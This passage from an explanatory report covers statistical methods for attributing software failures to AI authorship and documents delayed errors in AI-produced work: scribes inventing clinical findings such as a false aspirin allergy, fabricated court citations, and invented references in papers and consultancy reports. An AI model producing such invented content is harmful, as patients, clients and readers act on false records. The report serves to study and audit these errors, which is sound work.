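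The choice of statistical method can change the estimated effect. At the company that wanted to double its output, He and colleagues estimated that adoption raised each developer's monthly pull requests by 42%. When they also accounted for everything that affected all developers in a given month, the figure fell to 22%. Two newer methods, which compare adopters only with people who have not yet adopted, gave 14% and 18%, and neither estimate was significant at the 5% level. The older regression can give misleading results when an effect grows over time, because it compares later adopters with early ones who are still improving. In Alenezi's simulation, where the true effect was known, the regression's estimate was 8% to 16% too low. Failures are much rarer than pull requests, so a single firm should expect even less precise estimates of them.

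### Matching, negative controls and sensitivity analysis

Matching, which the Mynx researchers used, needs no planned rollout. The firm could match AI-written changes with human-written ones by repository, month, type of task and the developer's experience. It should match only on facts that were settled before the choice between AI and a human was made. Matching fails for types of task that only AI or only humans do.

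A negative control is a comparison in which AI authorship can't have had an effect, so any difference must come from something else. The firm could compare failure rates for changes merged in the year before it had AI tools. If developers who later became heavy AI users already had 1.2 times the failure rate of their colleagues, part of the ratio of 1.5 predates the tools. The adjusted ratio is 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25, provided that the earlier difference would have persisted without AI.

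A control of this kind exposed a false result in the company study. The researchers tested whether output jumped when new AI models came out, and they ran the same test on August 2025, a month without a release. They found an apparent effect as large as those for the real releases, and concluded that their estimates for the real releases reflected a general upward trend in AI use.

Sensitivity analysis shows how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Let *k* be how many times as often hard tasks fail as easy ones, and let *h*<sub>AI</sub> and *h*<sub>human</sub> be the shares of hard tasks in each group. If difficulty is the only confounder, it multiplies the rate ratio by

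[1 + *h*<sub>AI</sub>(*k* − 1)] / [1 + *h*<sub>human</sub>(*k* − 1)]

In the table of easy and hard tasks, *k* is 6 and the shares are 0.2 and 0.6, so the multiplier is 2 / 4, or 0.5, which turns a true ratio of 1.5 into 0.75.

The firm can also use the formula in reverse when it has no record of task difficulty. If the ratio is 1.5, hard tasks could explain the whole excess if they made up 40% of AI's work and 20% of people's. Someone who knows the teams can judge whether that is plausible. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a general version of this calculation, the E-value, in 2017. For a ratio of 1.5 the E-value is 2.4, which means that a confounder could not explain the whole excess if it multiplied the risk of failure by less than 2.4 and was less than 2.4 times as common in AI's work.

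### Safer changes and more failures

The number of failures is the number of changes multiplied by the failure rate per change, and AI can affect both. In the earlier case, where the firm would have merged 1,500 changes a month without AI, failures rise from 30 to 50 a month. Of the 20 additional failures, 10 come from merging 500 more changes at the old rate of 2%, and 10 come from the rise in the average rate to 2.5%.

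The failure rate can also fall while the number of failures rises. If AI lowered the average rate to 1.5% but doubled the firm's output to 3,000 changes, the firm would have 45 failures instead of 30. Something like this happened with reverts at the company that He and colleagues studied. With AI, the number of reverts per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times its earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times, so reverts became a smaller share of the work. Reverts are mostly used for problems found early, so this doesn't show that delayed failures followed the same pattern.

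Random assignment of tasks holds the amount of work fixed, so it measures only the failure rate. That is enough for a manager deciding who should do a given task, but deciding how many support staff to hire requires the number of failures. A staggered rollout can measure either the rate or the number.

The failure rate per change can also fall without the work becoming safer. If AI splits each task into two changes and the number of failures stays the same, the rate halves. Repairs also add to the number of changes. In one of Alenezi's simulated teams, which had weak testing and review, AI-generated code led to more frequent releases, but all of the increase was unplanned repair work. A firm can avoid both problems by dividing failures by completed tasks and not counting repairs as tasks.

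### The probability of causation

The designs above estimate an average effect, but a customer who has suffered an outage wants to know whether AI authorship caused that particular failure. The probability of causation is the chance that a failure in an AI-written change would not have happened if a person had written the change.

Let *r* be the human failure rate and *RR* the rate ratio. Of *N* AI-written changes, *RR* × *rN* fail. If people had written them, *rN* would have failed. Suppose those *rN* changes fail whoever writes them. The remaining (*RR* − 1)*rN* failures then happened only because AI wrote the change, and their share of all the failures is

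(*RR* − 1) / *RR*

At the firm, this probability is 0.5 / 1.5, or one third. It reaches one half when *RR* is 2, so AI authorship is the more likely explanation only when AI-written changes fail more than twice as often. Because the rate ratio is uncertain, the probability is too. With one month's 50 failures, its 95% interval runs from 0 to about 62%. With a full year's 600, it runs from about 21% to 43%.

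*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl 2013, first published in 2000) shows that the formula depends on the absence of confounding and on monotonicity, which here means that AI never prevents a failure that a person would have caused. Monotonicity is reasonable for a poison but doubtful for a coding tool, since people and models often make different mistakes.

Without monotonicity, the formula gives only a minimum. If there is no confounding, the probability of causation lies between

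max(0, *p*<sub>AI</sub> − *p*<sub>human</sub>) / *p*<sub>AI</sub> and min(*p*<sub>AI</sub>, 1 − *p*<sub>human</sub>) / *p*<sub>AI</sub>

where *p*<sub>AI</sub> and *p*<sub>human</sub> are the two failure rates. For the firm, with rates of 3% and 2%, the limits are one third and 1. The upper limit is possible because AI might have avoided all 20 failures that people would have caused and added 30 new ones. The failure rates would be exactly the same as if 20 of the 30 had been unavoidable.

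According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required a rate ratio above 2 before holding someone responsible for harm. This rule is cautious if there is no confounding, because a ratio above 2 guarantees that the exposure more likely than not caused the harm, but a lower ratio doesn't rule that out. Even if AI-written changes fail less often than human-written ones, AI may have caused a particular failure.

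When there is confounding, ordinary records alone put no limits on the probability. An experiment alone doesn't either, but the two together can. Return to the month in which AI got the easier tasks, when the firm had 35 failures, 15 of them in AI-written changes. Suppose an experiment shows that people doing all 2,000 tasks would have had 30. The minimum is then

(35 − 30) / 15 = one third

The crude rates of 1.5% and 2% would have given a minimum of zero.

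The combined limits can be surprisingly tight. In an invented lawsuit that Tian and Pearl describe, a man died after choosing to take a drug. In an experiment, 16 of 1,000 people assigned to the drug died, compared with 14 of 1,000 assigned to go without, so the simple formula gives a probability of only 12.5%. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 who took the drug died, compared with 28 of 1,000 who avoided it.

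Half the patients avoided the drug, so 28 deaths per 1,000 of them amount to 14 per 1,000 patients overall. The experiment predicts the same number if nobody takes the drug. So everyone who would have died without the drug avoided it. None of the people who chose it would have died otherwise, so the probability that the drug caused the man's death is 100%. Similarly, if people kept for themselves every task on which they would have failed, every failure in AI-written work would be due to AI.

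Kuroki (2012) later narrowed these limits in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* by using measurements of other characteristics. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows them using partial knowledge of how the causes are connected. In *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, Shu and Li (2026) proved formulas for the tightest possible limits when a cause has more than two values. A firm could then treat mixed authorship as a separate category.

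### Why a group rate cannot settle a single case

The one-third figure is an average over 30 failures that may have little in common. Suppose 12 of them were in payment code, where work written by people would have caused 2, and the other 18 were in code where work written by people would also have caused 18. Under the same two assumptions, the probability of causation is 10 / 12, or 83%, for each failure in payment code and zero for each of the others, so one third is wrong for every failure in the group.

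Dividing the work into narrower categories makes a statistical estimate more relevant but leaves fewer failures to calculate it from, and the estimate still describes a group of failures rather than a single one. It is best used as a starting point before considering evidence about the defect itself, such as the case grades described earlier.

Patel and colleagues found that changes to input checks and error handling predicted failure across their whole sample. But when they had a language model examine individual failures to see whether such a change was responsible, it linked the change to the failed test in only about a fifth of the cases. Most of the others failed for reasons the researchers could not identify.

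People tend to generalize from single failures when AI is involved. *WhatsCode* (2025) reports that AI-generated and human-written code at WhatsApp had equivalent bug rates, but staff attributed human errors to individual circumstances and treated AI errors as failures of the whole approach.

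## Finding delayed errors in AI-written documents and records

Errors in documents are harder to notice than software failures, which usually produce a sign such as an error message or a crash. A wrong sentence in a medical record or a report stays there until a reader recognizes the mistake or someone acts on it and the result goes badly. Many organizations also keep only the final version of a document, so an investigator can't look up who wrote a sentence the way they could use git's "blame" command to look up who wrote a line of code.

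Errors also spread as people and programs copy text from one document to the next. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. An interpreter made 20 errors in simulated visits, and one scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other carried 12. An error in an AI-written note can therefore come from a person, so an investigator has to find its earliest source before deciding who introduced it. The investigator then has to search for later copies, because correcting one document leaves the others wrong.

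### Clinical notes drafted by AI scribes

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial AI scribes on the same 142 consultations, none with a real patient. AI models searched the resulting 565 notes for possible errors. Two models then tried to refute each of the 5,898 possible errors that seemed important, and a third decided when they disagreed. This left 618 possible errors, with at least one in 31.3% of the notes.

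About a third of the confirmed errors were wrong information, such as a note that listed a heart tracing as done when the doctor had yet to arrange it. Another 29% were additions, including physical examinations recorded in notes on telephone calls, and 23% were omissions. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. Such an entry could stay in a record for years, then lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack.

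The scribes had no patient records, which made some errors more likely. If invented names, sexes and dates are not counted, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The reviewing standard affects this share far more. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of candidate errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in a sample had an error.

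The strict standard probably undercounts errors. Two doctors who didn't know the models' verdicts judged 32 of 33 confirmed errors to be genuine. They also judged all 13 of the rejected errors they saw to be genuine, though Fox and colleagues point out that doctors may tend to agree with whatever they are asked to check.

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) studied real visits at a California health system in 2024. Doctors rated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes, typically about four hours after the visit. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it in 5.3%.

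A scribe produced these drafts, but it is harder to establish who wrote the note that a doctor signs, because doctors edit the drafts by different amounts. Some changed 2% of the words on average and others nearly 70%, and doctors made no edits to about 15% of the notes for which the vendor had data. A hospital that keeps the recording, the draft and the signed note can find out whether the scribe or the doctor introduced an error.

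Neither study followed patients to see whether an error harmed them. *AI Scribes in Health Care* describes the scribes' effect on clinical outcomes as largely unexamined. Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, has found wrong drug names and diagnoses in records that scribes produced for the National Health Service (NHS) (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*). Regulators treat none of the 27 scribes the NHS uses as a medical device, so the rules for reporting device incidents probably don't cover these errors.

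### Court filings with invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court cases involving material that AI made up. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin generally counts a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on such material, so an opponent's allegation usually isn't enough. The database therefore leaves out any invented citation that no judge noticed or mentioned.

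Courts often infer AI use from the error. In one entry in Charlotin's database, a bankruptcy court in Georgia couldn't find a case that a debtor had cited and suggested that the citation might be an AI "hallucination". Charlotin marks the AI use in that case as "Implied". The inference is usually reasonable, since people seldom invent a court case by accident, but it means the database can't show whether AI-written filings contain more invented citations than human-written ones. If an invented citation is treated as evidence of AI, human-written filings will appear to contain almost none.

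Robert reports that the number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. But cases also reach the database late. It had about 712 at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, the database now has

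2,334 − (462 + 435 + 376 + 117) = 944

cases from before 2026, so about a quarter of them were missing at the time. If the third quarter of 2026 is equally incomplete, its real total is about 500, and there has been no fall.

These dates also show only when a court ruled. No published study appears to measure how long invented citations went unnoticed after filing. Fewer invented cases wouldn't necessarily mean fewer errors. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) warns that AI can also produce arguments that subtly hurt the client, which searching for missing cases wouldn't reveal.

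### False references in research papers

Two large audits in 2026 looked for references to research that doesn't exist. Maxim Topaz's team at Columbia University checked biomedical papers and found that one in 2,828 papers from 2023 had at least one such reference, compared with one in 458 from 2025 and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 146,932 invented references entered three preprint collections and PubMed Central, an archive of journal papers, in 2025.

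Neither team established who wrote any particular reference. Zhao and colleagues searched for the titles of 111 million references. Some titles had no match even before AI tools were common, because of formatting errors or obscure sources. The researchers used the earlier share of unmatched titles as a baseline and attributed the later excess to AI. Papers whose wording suggested AI use also had more unmatched references, which supports this explanation. Topaz's team could not determine the cause of the false references it found. Practical Neurology lists misconduct and paper mills, which sell fake research, among the possible causes.

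The two estimates are far apart. Zhao and colleagues estimated that AI had invented 0.27% of references in PubMed Central in August 2025, which is one for every seven papers at about 51 references per paper. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that Topaz's team found 4,046 false references in 2,810 papers. The team's rate for 2025 works out at about one for every 320 papers. This rate is probably lower partly because the team checked only references with a standard identifier, which an invented paper may well lack. The team also didn't measure how many false references it missed.

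Individual cases need checking by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 464 suspicious references in computing education papers and confirmed only 30 as invented. One had the title and venue of a real paper, but every listed author was wrong. Zhao and colleagues' title search would have accepted it.

Topaz's May 2026 audit covered papers published since January 2023, so some false references had been in print for more than three years by then. Journals had caught few of them. In a set of biology preprints that Zhao and colleagues followed to publication, 85.3% of the unmatched references remained in the journal version. Some nonexistent papers now have entries in Google Scholar because other papers cite them, so someone who looks one up may conclude that it is real.

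### False references in consultancy reports

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations has released its correspondence about a report on welfare compliance that Deloitte completed on July 4, 2025. Seven weeks later, a journalist sent the department an academic's list of errors, including two books that their supposed author confirmed did not exist. Deloitte staff apologized for what they called poorly transcribed citations. On September 2, Deloitte told the Department of Finance that the AI tools it had used to format citations and summarize a court case had likely contributed to the errors. The employment department complained that Deloitte had never told it this, and asked Deloitte to return the final payment of A$97,587.

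Deloitte admitted AI's role in its work, which is stronger evidence than a guess based on the errors. It maintained that its corrections didn't affect the findings. It sent the department versions with the changes marked, but labeled the email "Not for distribution".

The evidence against KPMG is weaker. The firm published a report on AI agents in October 2025 and withdrew it about eight months later, after the bank UBS, the NHS and two transport operators said that its descriptions of their AI use were wrong. *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPTZero, which sells AI detection, found the errors and attributed them to AI. The four organizations' statements show that the report was wrong, but not that AI caused the errors.

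Errors can remain in documents even longer. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* covers reports that PwC published between 2024 and 2026, which drew attention only in the summer of 2026.

### Auditing released work at random

Most of these errors came to light because an outsider decided to check. An organization can check its own documents without waiting for a complaint, by auditing a random sample of what it has released:

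1. Managers write down what counts as a serious error, such as one that could change a treatment, a payment or a legal argument.
2. Someone who will not review the documents draws equal numbers of AI-written and human-written ones at random, from the same period and of the same kinds.
3. That person removes names, tool labels and other signs of authorship, then mixes the two groups.
4. Reviewers get the source material, such as the recording of a consultation or the cited cases, because they can't spot an omission from the document alone.
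5. Two reviewers read each document separately, and a third person confirms the errors they report.
6. Only then does anyone reveal the author classes and compare the error rates.

Reviewers may recognize AI-written text by its style, though such guesses are unreliable. Asking them at the end to guess who wrote each document shows how well the blinding worked.

The human-written documents are essential for comparison because the measured error rate depends heavily on the reviewing standard. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe vendor in which reviewers found invented information in 31% of AI-drafted notes and 20% of doctors' own notes on the same visits. An audit of the AI notes alone would have produced an alarming figure without the doctors' rate to compare it to. At these rates, the one-sided test used earlier needs about 190 notes of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the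 difference, compared with 3,000 to tell 3% from 2%.

An audit that finds nothing is also informative. If a share *p* of all documents contains a serious error, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of documents contain a serious error, the chance of finding none in 300 documents is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 4.9%. So if reviewers find no serious error in 300 documents, the rate is probably below about 1%, because at a higher rate they would have found at least one error more than 95% of the time. This upper limit is approximately 3/*n* for *n* documents, which is often called the rule of three. If the reviewers find one serious error in the 300 documents, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

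The limit applies to each author class separately, so 300 clean documents, 150 from each class, would show only that each class's rate is probably below 2%. The limit also holds only if the reviewers catch every serious error in the documents they read.

### Estimating the errors that reviewers miss

Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count wild animals, can estimate how many errors the reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors in a set of documents, another finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second reviewer caught 10 of the first reviewer's 20, or half. If that reviewer also caught half of all the errors, the total is 30:

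20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so both missed an estimated 5. With such small numbers, the 95% interval for the total runs from about 26 to 42.

The calculation assumes that an error one reviewer finds is no easier for the other to find. In practice, some errors are obvious to everyone and others to hardly anyone. Suppose there are 40 errors, 20 obvious ones that each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching and 20 subtle ones that each has a 10% chance of catching. On average, each reviewer finds 20 errors, and about 16 are the same. The estimate is then

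20 × 20 / 16 = 25

The reviewers found 24 different errors and would conclude that they had missed only one, but they actually missed 16. If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, a clean audit of 300 documents would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.7% instead of 1%.

Shared blind spots are a particular danger when AI does the checking. Two copies of the same model are likely to miss many of the same errors, so their agreement would make the estimate too low. Using different models may not solve this, since programs written by different models also failed together more often than chance would explain. Omissions are probably the worst case. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which an AI checker agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries, but checking a note's statements one by one won't reveal what the note leaves out.

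The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer reports something that isn't an error, the other will rarely report it too, which lowers the overlap, so a third person has to confirm each reported error before anyone calculates the estimate.

It helps to pair reviewers who are likely to miss different things, such as a clinician who listens to the recording and an AI model that compares the note with a transcript. In theory, estimating subtle errors separately would correct the total, but in the example the reviewers would usually find no subtle errors in common, so the formula would divide by zero. A more practical approach is to plant omissions and other subtle errors in copies of the documents and count how many each reviewer catches, as engineers do with defects in software.
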